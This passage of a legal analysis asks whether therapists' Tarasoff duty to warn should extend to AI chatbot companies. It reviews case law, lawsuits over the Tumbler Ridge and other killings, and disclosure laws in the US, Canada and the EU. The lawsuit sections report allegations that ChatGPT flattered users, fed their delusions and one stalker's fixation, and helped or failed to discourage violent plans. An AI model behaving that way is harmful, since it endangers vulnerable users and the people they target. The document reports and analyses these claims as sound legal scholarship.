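In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California took the facts from a complaint by Tatiana Tarasoff's parents, which it had to treat as true at that stage. In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley. He told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana.

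Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained him, decided he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and stopped any further attempt to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her in October, shortly after she returned.

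Under the common law, people generally have no duty to control another person's conduct or warn those he endangers. A man who overhears a murder threat in a café, for example, has no duty to warn the intended victim. Courts make an exception when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the likely victim. The judges found that Poddar's relationship with his therapists was enough. They compared the case to earlier ones in which doctors were liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.

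The duty applies when a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim, which may mean warning her, telling the police or doing something else. The judges decided only that Tarasoff's parents could amend their complaint and sue, not that Poddar's therapists had been negligent.

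Telling the police did not end the case against the therapists, because nobody had warned Tarasoff or her family. A provider under the same duty might have to warn a target as well as make a referral. The campus officers had met Poddar and heard Moore's concerns, but the judges found that the officers owed Tarasoff no duty to warn because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar.

The therapists also argued that patients would not speak freely without a promise of confidentiality. The judges agreed that therapists should not routinely reveal threats, since patients carry out few of them, and that any disclosure should be discreet and go no further than necessary. But they concluded that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Psychiatrists' organisations objected that predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The judges answered that the chance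 of saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings.

Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He would not have made anyone liable for failing to predict violence, and he wrote that the majority's test led into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

Justice Clark dissented, warning that some potentially violent people would avoid treatment, that others would hide their thoughts, and that a warning would destroy the trust on which treatment depends. Because far more patients make threats than are dangerous, he expected the duty to increase violence overall. He cited a study of 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. A court ruling led to their transfer to such hospitals anyway, and over the next year only seven did or threatened anything serious enough to send them back.

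### How later law changed the duty

Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered a threat against no particular person. A teenager in county custody had said that he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood if released. The county sent him home on leave without telling his mother, the police or the neighbours. Within 24 hours, he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away.

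The judges held, by five votes to two, that the county had no duty to warn, because the boy was one of a large group of possible victims and nobody could have identified him in advance. They thought warnings about every such offender would be too numerous to help anyone, and that telling the police would achieve little unless the police also had a duty to act. Justice Tobriner, who had written the Tarasoff opinion, dissented. He pointed out that if the offender's mother had known about the threat, she could have watched her son and kept him away from small children.

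California's legislature narrowed the duty in 1985. Under section 43.92 of the state's Civil Code, a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police has met the duty.

Washington's supreme court widened the duty to warn in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), holding that a psychiatrist could owe a duty to any foreseeable victim, even one whom the patient had never identified. The patient in that case, an outpatient, had killed his former fiancée and one of her sons, then himself. During years of treatment he had spoken of suicidal and sometimes homicidal thoughts, but he had not told his psychiatrist that he meant to harm either victim.

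In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior counts 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn, 17 with a permissive rule that lets therapists disclose a threat but does not require it, and four with neither.

Canada's leading case, *Smith v. Jones* (1999), was about permission to disclose a danger. A man charged with sexually assaulting a prostitute had told a psychiatrist, whom his own lawyer had hired, about a plan to kidnap, rape and kill others. Lawyer-client privilege protected that conversation. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the psychiatrist to reveal the danger anyway, because it met three tests:

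- **Clarity:** the danger is to an identifiable person or group, and there is evidence for it, such as a plan or earlier violence.
- **Seriousness:** the victim could die or suffer serious bodily harm.
- **Imminence:** the threat creates a sense of urgency, even if the attack might be some time away.

Prostitutes in one part of Vancouver were a specific enough group. The decision did not make anyone liable for staying silent.

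These rules could lead to different results if the man in the custody case had told a therapist what he told ChatGPT.

| Rule | Who must be in danger | What else is needed | Would it cover the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarasoff, 1976 | A foreseeable victim | The therapist concludes, or should conclude, that the patient is seriously dangerous | Perhaps, after he loses his appeal |
| California statute, 1985 | A reasonably identifiable victim | The patient communicates a serious threat of physical violence | Doubtful: she is easy to identify, but his remarks are vague |
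| Volk, Washington, 2016 | Any foreseeable victim | The therapist fails to take reasonable care | Perhaps, along with a court clerk who happened to be in the way |
| Smith v. Jones, Canada, 1999 | An identifiable person or group | A clear, serious and imminent danger | The therapist might be allowed to warn her, but the evidence of a plan is thin |

### Did the duty make people safer?

The Tarasoff majority dismissed as speculation the fear that patients would avoid therapy. The economist Griffin Edwards tested that fear in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). States had adopted different duties at different times, so he could compare how homicide rates changed when a mandatory duty took effect with how they changed elsewhere in the same years. His model controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes. Mandatory duties were associated with 5% more homicides.

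Edwards's explanation, which is close to Clark's, is that some people who might become violent avoid treatment because the therapist may have to report them. State homicide rates cannot show whether this happened, because they do not record which killers had avoided treatment.

The effect also seems too large. By a widely cited estimate, serious mental illness accounts for about 4% of violence in the United States. If its share of homicides is similar, killings by people with such illnesses would have had to more than double to raise the total by 5%. The comparison is rough, since many people in therapy have no serious mental illness, but it gives reason to suspect something else contributed to the increase.

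Many states adopted their rules in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the crack trade drove up homicides much more in some places than in others, so a comparison between states could mistake some of that rise for an effect of the law. Therapists may also have behaved similarly whatever their state's rule was. In a national survey published in 1984, Givelber, Bowers and Blitch found that therapists outside California widely believed that Tarasoff applied to them too.

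The study is therefore a reason to take Clark's warning seriously, but a weak basis for estimating how many deaths the duty has caused. There also does not seem to be good evidence that the duty has saved lives overall.

Whether the same harm would occur with chatbots is also uncertain. A man who stops confiding in a therapist loses treatment that might have made him less dangerous. A chatbot might have been calming him down, or it might have been feeding his grievance, for example by telling him for two months that a judge was corrupt.

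### The argument for extending the duty

Lior argues that courts should recognise a narrow duty for AI companies. The argument depends on four premises:

1. A provider has a special relationship with its users.
2. It sometimes knows that one of them may be dangerous.
3. It can judge well enough whether he will hurt someone, and whom.
4. It can do something to protect that person.

If all four are true, a provider is in much the same position as Poddar's therapists.

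**The special relationship** is the hardest premise to establish. A therapist takes on, examines and tries to treat a patient, whereas an AI provider lets almost anyone open an account. Lior argues that the principle behind Tarasoff can be adapted to new relationships. The Tarasoff judges noted that courts had repeatedly added to the list of special relationships because they were reluctant to abandon the general rule. Some users also treat a chatbot as a therapist, as Dadig allegedly did.

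The decision about the campus police is a serious obstacle to extending the duty to AI companies. Those officers had questioned Poddar in person, and the court still found that they had no special relationship with him, while an OpenAI reviewer has only read what a user typed. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a federal appeals court applying California law also found no special relationship between an ordinary website and a user who died after buying drugs through it. ChatGPT differs from that website because it writes its own replies, sometimes to the same person every night for months. A court could find that difference important, but it would be making new law.

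Plaintiffs cannot avoid this problem by proving that OpenAI foresaw the danger. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's supreme court confirmed that foreseeability does not create a duty to protect people from a danger somebody else created. The plaintiff must first show a special relationship or another recognised exception.

**Knowledge** is much easier to establish in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI's staff had debated the messages. They disagreed about the danger, but so did Moore and Powelson, and the judges let Tarasoff's parents sue both. The judges left open whether Moore could excuse himself by saying he had followed orders. British Columbia's suit also accuses OpenAI's leaders of overruling staff who wanted to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

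A company probably can't deny knowledge just because a manager disagreed with the staff who were worried. But the manager's decision could still have been reasonable. The Tarasoff judges wrote that therapists are not negligent merely because hindsight shows they judged wrongly, and the same protection would presumably apply to OpenAI.

A flag is weaker evidence of what a company knew if nobody there read it. Lior discusses a lawsuit over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas, who used Google's chatbot. The complaint alleges that Google flagged his account 38 times in five weeks but never restricted it. If staff read those flags, the company knew a great deal about him. If they did not, the flags are mainly evidence that Google had good reason to look at his account.

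Foreseeing harm is difficult even for trained clinicians, as Lior acknowledges. The Tarasoff court judged therapists by the standards of their profession, but chat reviewers have no established profession to set such standards. A court might apply the standards that threat assessors use. It might also hold a company to its own written criteria, although that would give companies a reason to write vague criteria.

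In Thompson, the Supreme Court of California quoted an example of how many mistakes even an excellent test would make. Suppose one person in 1,000 will kill, and a test is right 95% of the time. Among 100,000 people, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 future killers, but it would also flag 4,995 harmless people. Justice Tobriner objected that the example was about locking people up, while the case was about warning a mother. A discreet warning does much less harm than confinement, so a court can accept more mistakes. The harm done by a visit from armed police falls between the two.

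A provider must also be able to foresee who is in danger. OpenAI's argument that the Tumbler Ridge attacker never mentioned her school or the plaintiffs is strong under Thompson, because visitors to a large shopping mall are a much bigger group than the small children in one neighbourhood. The plaintiffs could answer that the Thompson judges were protecting parole and probation, which the legislature had chosen to keep despite the risk. OpenAI runs no comparable public programme.

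**The ability to protect** is a more promising basis for a duty. A provider can intervene in several ways, from closing an account to calling the police. Lior also argues that a duty would be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because companies have weaker confidentiality obligations. This is a fair legal point, since a therapist who warns someone has to break a professional promise, but it is less convincing as a moral argument, because weak privacy laws do not show that users care less about their privacy.

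Calling the police may also fail to protect the target, as it did in Poddar's case. The provider may then need to warn the target as well, even though it is hard to find the right person.

Together, the premises fit best when a user has threatened someone by name over a long period, staff have read the chats, and the company knows how to reach the target. They fit badly when software has flagged one violent message that mentions nobody.

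### A reason not to look

In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, Lior (2026) proposes a narrow duty to warn that would begin only when an AI system has flagged a user's behaviour and people have reviewed it. A company would not be liable for the many messages that none of its staff had read.

But if the duty covered only cases that staff had read, reading them would be a legal risk. Suppose software flags 1,000 users a week and staff have time to review 600. If the company lays off half its reviewers, they will read only 300, and the company will owe a duty in at most 300 cases instead of 600, even though just as many of its users will be dangerous.

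Lior recognises that a duty could tempt companies to stop monitoring, and expects courts to reject wilful blindness. A court could easily do so if a company switched off its flagging system the week after a shooting, but would have more trouble if the company let a backlog of flagged conversations grow and cited a limited budget.

Courts could instead hold a company responsible for whatever it should have known. Ignorance would then be no defence, but the company would have a strong reason to examine everybody's conversations more closely. Lior warns that a broad duty could encourage surveillance of users and give governments access to what companies collect. In the United States, such a duty might even violate the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

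A legislature could reduce both problems with a law modelled on California's protection for therapists. The law could require companies to review serious flags promptly, and protect them from lawsuits if they followed a reasonable procedure. The protection would have to cover reasonable decisions not to refer someone to the police. If it covered only referrals, the safest policy for a company would be to refer every doubtful case.

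### Suing over what the chatbot wrote

Plaintiffs can avoid much of the argument about special relationships if they can show that ChatGPT helped create the danger, because people ordinarily have to take care that their own conduct does not endanger others. For example, a gun shop owner may have no duty to report an angry man he overhears in the street, but he can be liable if he sells that man a gun.

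Most of the lawsuits therefore combine complaints about OpenAI's silence with complaints about ChatGPT's replies. The phrase "failure to warn" can refer to either kind of complaint. In product cases, it usually means that a company failed to tell people about its product's dangers, rather than that it failed to tell a target about a dangerous user.

| Lawsuit | Main claims | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
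| Tumbler Ridge | Negligence, including the failure to alert police | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases; the judge has ordered most of the chat logs made public |
| Jane Doe, California | Negligently letting a dangerous man use ChatGPT, defective design, failure to warn | No ruling on the duty reported |
| Soelberg's estate, Connecticut killing | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition | A federal judge refused to halt or dismiss the case because of a similar one in state court |
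| Florida State University | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman or helped him plan | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss |
| State attorneys general | OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not | No ruling reported |

Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school during the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting sued OpenAI in California on September 2, 2026. They accuse the company of making a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims in total after 30 new plaintiffs joined. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province's government sued later that month.

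OpenAI wants British Columbia's courts to hear the cases. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, the company argues that the cases raise questions about the province's police, mental health treatment, gun rules and schools, and that most of the witnesses are there. A trial there would make it easier for OpenAI to argue that local institutions share the blame. Losing there could also cost OpenAI less, since Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

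The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ruled on December 3 that OpenAI had not justified keeping the chat logs secret. She ordered their release on December 8, except for conversations about explosives and other weapons. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes her as calling ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems "a central issue" in the cases. A court could therefore reject a duty to call the police and still let the families sue over the responses.

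**Jane Doe.** This case is the closest to Tarasoff because the man's alleged target was a particular woman, his former girlfriend. She says OpenAI had once deactivated his account after flagging him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She alleges that the company knew he was dangerous but neither warned the people named in his chats nor cut off his access, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

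Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), begins with negligent entrustment, the claim that someone gave a dangerous thing to a person likely to misuse it, such as a car to a drunk driver. This claim suits a case in which a company had already banned a user and then let him back. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards that made the model reject false premises, and that removing them made it foreseeable that ChatGPT would reinforce fixation on identifiable people.

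Suzanne Adams's estate sued OpenAI over her killing in Connecticut. Its lawyers call the suit the first against OpenAI over a homicide (Edelson PC, *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, 2026). The estate of her son, Soelberg, brought a separate federal case. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the son's estate alleges OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate users.

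In March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss that case or wait for the consolidated state cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused because he doubted that the state cases would resolve everything, Courthouse News reported in *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He also reasoned that OpenAI may have known different things about the risk of self-harm and the risk to other people, according to the Daily Journal. His ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

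In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is stronger than it would be in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because there is no public evidence that OpenAI's staff had read the gunman's chats. The claim that ChatGPT helped him plan does not depend on whether staff had read them.

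**State attorneys general.** Florida's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in April 2026 and sued it in June. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight more states sued on October 14. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage violence. A state that sues over misleading claims may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is probably the hardest thing for a victim's family to prove.

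In California, a family suing a company for negligence must prove that its conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. The Tumbler Ridge families would need evidence that a call to the police in June 2025 could have prevented an attack eight months later. If they sue over ChatGPT's replies, they must show the replies made a difference to someone already interested in mass shootings.

Claims of defective design face another difficulty because the strictest form of liability applies only to products. Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have usually treated software as a service. But the California decision cited for this is a 1984 tax case, so it is weak authority on whether a chatbot can be a defective product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot allegedly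 contributed to a boy's suicide.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects American internet companies from many lawsuits over what their users post. Courts may not treat a company as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If one man threatens another on a social network, the victim generally cannot sue the network for carrying the message.

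Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, is a poor fit for a claim that OpenAI should have called the police. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman sued a modelling website that allegedly knew two rapists were using it to find victims. A federal appeals court let her case continue because the company could have warned its users without removing or changing anything they had posted. OpenAI could also have reported the Tumbler Ridge attacker without changing her chats.

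It is less clear whether Section 230 covers what ChatGPT writes. It does not protect a company from liability for information the company helped to create, and a chatbot composes its own sentences. A company could reply that the model's output depends on the user's prompt and on text other people wrote. The law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it does not protect generative AI, but statements legislators make decades later do not bind judges.

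OpenAI has also relied on the First Amendment. A widow whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting has answered that the amendment cannot protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The judge in the Character.AI case was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech.

Some practical help with crime can lead to liability even if it is speech. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer had followed it. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI would not concede this, and its usage policies forbid violence. The plaintiffs would need to persuade a court that a company can be liable for giving an individual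 user dangerous help that it did not intend to give.

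## What does the law allow or require companies to disclose?

An AI company needs legal permission to share what a user wrote with the police. American, Canadian and European laws all give that permission when somebody's life is in danger. Few laws require companies to report users, and the broadest requirement, in the European Union, may not cover chatbots.

### The emergency exception in American law

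The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from revealing their contents. One exception, in section 2702 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (2010), lets a company give messages to a government body if the company believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. A parallel exception covers account records, such as a user's name and address.

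Good faith means the company honestly believes there is an emergency, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. In 2001, Congress required a reasonable belief in an immediate danger, but a year later it dropped the words "reasonably" and "immediate" from the rule on message contents. The danger must still be too urgent for the company to wait for a warrant, for example.

In the custody case, nothing the man wrote in September would qualify for the exception. By the night his appeal failed, a reviewer who had read about the rifle could honestly believe that the judge or the man himself was in danger. The exception covers danger to anyone, including the user, so OpenAI's decision not to call the police about suicidal users is its own policy.

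The exception doesn't require disclosure, so a company can refuse even a genuine emergency request from the police. It also applies only to disclosures to the government. A provider would need a different exception to describe the man's messages to the judge herself, because the Act protects the meaning of a message as well as its exact words. The provider could instead tell the police and hope they warned her. If a court extended the therapists' duty to AI companies and required them to warn targets directly, that duty could conflict with the Act.

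Anthropic's privacy policy is broader than this exception because it also allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property. If the Act covers Claude, Anthropic can't create an exception through its own policy. It might argue that users consented by accepting the policy, but a court would have to decide whether that counts as consent. FindLaw's copy of section 2702 also lists an exception for evidence of a crime that a company obtained inadvertently. A company that runs software to find violent chats would struggle to argue that it found them inadvertently.

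### Does the Act cover chatbots?

The Act applies to services that let users send or receive electronic messages, and to services that store or process data for the public. Pervaiz (2026) examines how these almost forty-year-old definitions apply to AI. They are hard to apply to ChatGPT because someone who writes to it isn't sending a message to another person. OpenAI could be seen as the recipient, like a shop that gets a letter from a customer, and the Act doesn't stop a recipient from sharing a message.

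Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act does apply. For more than 20 years, American courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though the other party is only a computer. They have also treated search queries and entries in online forms as protected contents. Pfefferkorn thinks the same reasoning covers prompts and chatbot replies. The surveillance-law experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell use the Act's legislative history to reach a similar conclusion about prompts.

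US investigators have acted as though the Act applies. A Homeland Security agent cited it when seeking a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the citation from a template for email warrants. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, but the warrant is sealed, so outsiders can't see which law it relied on.

Police can sometimes get a user's chat records without going to the company. In a vandalism case described in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, the suspect reportedly gave officers his passcode and let them search his phone, where they found incriminating ChatGPT conversations.

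Whether the Act applies matters most when the threat is unclear. A company that honestly believes someone is about to be killed can call the police either way. If it is only concerned about a user, the Act would forbid it to give the police his chats unless another exception applied, and he could sue if it did so unlawfully. Without the Act, the main limits would be the company's own privacy policy and state law. Whether the Act applies also affects private lawsuits, because it limits what litigants can subpoena from a provider, as Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) explains.

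### Permission in Canada and Europe

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, lets a company disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The recipient could be the target, so a provider could warn the judge directly. But it would then have to tell the user in writing, without delay, that it had disclosed his information.

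A company that feared provoking him could use another provision, which doesn't require notice. It lets a company report to a government body on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a past, current or imminent crime. OpenAI mentioned privacy when it explained its caution over the Tumbler Ridge account, but Canadian privacy law would probably have let it report the account if its managers had judged the danger serious enough.

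The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to use or share personal data when this is necessary to protect someone's "vital interests", which essentially means their life. Under the regulation's introductory notes, this is a last resort when the person at risk is not the user. Reporting possible crimes to the authorities is also a legitimate interest under these notes, so a company might rely on that instead.

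Health information is harder to share. The GDPR's vital-interests rule for health data applies only if the person the data is about is physically or legally unable to consent. A man who describes his depression and then threatens a judge can consent but presumably wouldn't, so a provider would need another legal basis to share what he wrote about his depression, or would have to leave it out.

### Europe's duty to report

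Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, whether the crime has already happened or is only likely. When a service becomes aware of information that raises such a suspicion, it must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which country is concerned, it can inform Europol, the EU's police agency. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

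Suspicion is a lower threshold than the "imminent and credible risk" that OpenAI uses. If Article 18 applied, a reviewer who suspected that the man in the custody case was likely to attack the judge in a few weeks would have to report him. But the duty applies only once the company becomes aware of the information, and the Digital Services Act doesn't require it to monitor everything its users write. A flag that nobody has read may not count as awareness.

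It isn't settled whether a chatbot is a hosting service, which the Digital Services Act defines as one that stores information provided by a user at that user's request. A saved chat partly fits, because the company keeps the user's messages so they can return to them. But the chatbot writes the rest of the chat, and the company could argue that storage is incidental to producing replies.

A threat would normally be in the user's own messages, which fit the definition best, so there is a reasonable case that Article 18 applies to chatbots. No EU court appears to have ruled on this. If Article 18 does apply, OpenAI would have had to report the boy in Finland as soon as its staff suspected what he was planning, assuming any of them had seen his queries.

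### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), on June 10, 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would cover chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship or therapy, if they have enough users or the government designates them. ChatGPT would probably qualify. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules.

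Companies would have to reduce the risk that their chatbots encourage violence, or manipulate users into emotional attachments that cut them off from other people or reality. They would also have to reduce the risk of seven kinds of harmful content, including incitement to violence and terrorist material. A private person's home address isn't one of the seven, so a company whose chatbot gave one to a stalker would usually breach none of these duties.

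If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open at the time and offers contact with a person. The same rule would apply to suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

A user who writes that he is going to break his landlord's legs would probably trigger this rule. The man in the custody case might not, because he never clearly states an intention. The bill doesn't require the threat to be credible, so a woman who writes that she is going to strangle her sister might get the same interruption as someone who means it. The bill also doesn't specify how soon the chatbot could resume the conversation.

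None of this would require the company to call the police. The Commission would have to publish guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), after consulting the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. A chatbot company's legal duty to act responsibly doesn't include following them, but if a victim sued for negligence, a court might still treat them as evidence of what a careful company would do.

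Each company would also have to send the Commission a digital safety plan describing its criteria and procedures for notifying police, "if any". A company without a procedure could apparently comply by reporting that it has none. A company that had notified police would have to give the number of notifications, name each agency and explain the circumstances.

The company would have to publish the plan but leave out the circumstances and other details that could prejudice an investigation. It might also withhold its criteria as confidential technical information. The public would normally learn how many reports OpenAI had made and to which agencies, which is more than OpenAI disclosed about its 200 referrals.

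The bill defers the decision on whether to make companies notify the police. The minister would have to begin a review within three years of that part of the law taking effect, and report within a year of completing it. The report would have to recommend whether to impose the duty.

Culture minister Marc Miller mentioned Tumbler Ridge when defending the bill before a parliamentary committee, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). But as introduced, the bill wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the attacker's account in June 2025. The guidelines might have given a stronger argument to employees who wanted to call the police, and OpenAI would have had to describe its threshold to a regulator.

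C-34 is not yet law. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, reported that the House of Commons heritage committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of November 16. By December 5, one day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Most of the debate has been about banning under-16s from social media and defining online hatred. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, wrote that it was unclear whether the prime minister's September promise to address AI safety referred to this bill or a separate one.

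### American chatbot bills

No US state or federal law appears to require AI companies to report users' threats to the police. By November, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. The tracker has a label for bills that require emergency reports to police, but in the August version, by Gluck and Fryc (2026), none of the listed bills appears to have that label. That version covered bills that had passed at least one chamber and some inactive ones, so it could omit newly introduced bills.

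The laws that did pass mostly deal with self-harm, children, and telling users they are talking to a machine. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, counted 11 states with such laws in June, and Hawaii and others followed. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that only Connecticut and Rhode Island extended their crisis rules to harm to others or imminent violence. MultiState describes these rules as requiring companies to refer the user to crisis services, so the target may never hear about the threat.

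The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) describes a California bill that would have gone further by requiring a person to review some conversations. Companies would have had to monitor companion chatbots, a category that can include ChatGPT, for credible statements of intent to harm oneself or others. After the first such statement, the user would get a warning and a crisis line number. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had read the statement in context and decided what to do.

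Under the bill, the moderator could notify the authorities but wouldn't have to. The committee's analysis mentions no deadline for the review, so someone in crisis might wait hours without a reply. The bill's protection for a target would depend on how quickly the company worked and on its own policy for moderators. Gluck and Fryc listed the bill as inactive by August.

### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

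Under section 2258A of Title 18, American law already requires online providers with actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. Large providers can be fined up to $850,000 the first time they knowingly and wilfully fail to report. The law expressly does not require providers to monitor users or search for this material.

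Many companies search anyway. The law defines a provider using the same two categories as the Stored Communications Act, so if a court found that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, it might also have to decide whether AI companies must make these reports. OpenAI and Anthropic already make them in large numbers.

A similar duty for threats would be harder to apply. An abuse image is usually illegal whatever its owner intends, but a violent message may be a plan or a joke. The national centre also receives every report about abuse images and passes it to a suitable police force. No equivalent body exists for threats, so a provider that knows only a username and a rough location may not know which police force to call.

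| Law or bill | Must the company report? | What triggers the rule? | Must the company look for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency exception | No, but it may | An honest belief in an emergency involving death or serious injury | No |
| US law on child sexual abuse material | Yes | Actual knowledge of apparent material | No |
| EU Article 18 | Yes, if it is a hosting service | Awareness of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | No |
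| Canada's Bill C-34, as introduced | No, but guidelines would say when it should | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | No general search, but the chatbot must react to stated intentions |
| California's AB 1988, inactive | No | Two credible statements within 72 hours trigger human review | Yes |

### Why compelled searches could backfire

The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, doesn't stop a private company from searching its own records and reporting what it finds to the police. But if the government requires the company to search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. The search would then have to meet constitutional standards, which often means getting a warrant. The government can't get a warrant for every ChatGPT user.

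The Fourth Amendment may apply to a private company's search even when the government encourages the search without requiring it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug and alcohol tests that federal rules merely allowed private railways to carry out, because the government had strongly encouraged them. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable for railway safety. A law compelling companies to scan chats would therefore not automatically be unconstitutional, but defendants would have a serious argument against it.

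*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how this can affect a prosecution. AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email to a known abuse image, and AOL forwarded the email to the national centre, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four. A federal appeals court held that the centre was a government body, or at least acted as the government's agent, and that it had searched further than AOL by opening the email. Courts later let prosecutors use the evidence anyway, because the centre had acted in good faith.

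The duty to report didn't make AOL itself a government agent, because the law required AOL to report abuse images it found but let it decide whether to scan for them. Another federal appeals court had given this reason in *United States v. Stevenson* (2013). Requiring AI companies to report threats that their staff have read would therefore carry much less constitutional risk than requiring them to scan every chat. AB 1988 would have required monitoring, so a defendant could have challenged evidence from that monitoring even though the bill left reports to the police optional.

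Ackerman also suggests that human review could help a later prosecution. Suppose OpenAI's software flags one message from the man in the custody case, and the company sends the police two months of chats that no employee has read. Courts haven't settled whether he has a constitutional right to privacy in those chats, as Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines New Terrain* (2026) notes. If he does, the police might need a warrant to read them. But if reviewers had already read them all, the police would learn little more than the company already knew.

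Losing evidence matters less in an emergency. If the chats lead officers to the judge's house in time, she is safe even if a court later excludes the chats as evidence. Police can also act without a warrant when someone is in immediate danger. The greater risk is that a compulsory scanning law would produce many reports that prosecutors couldn't use.

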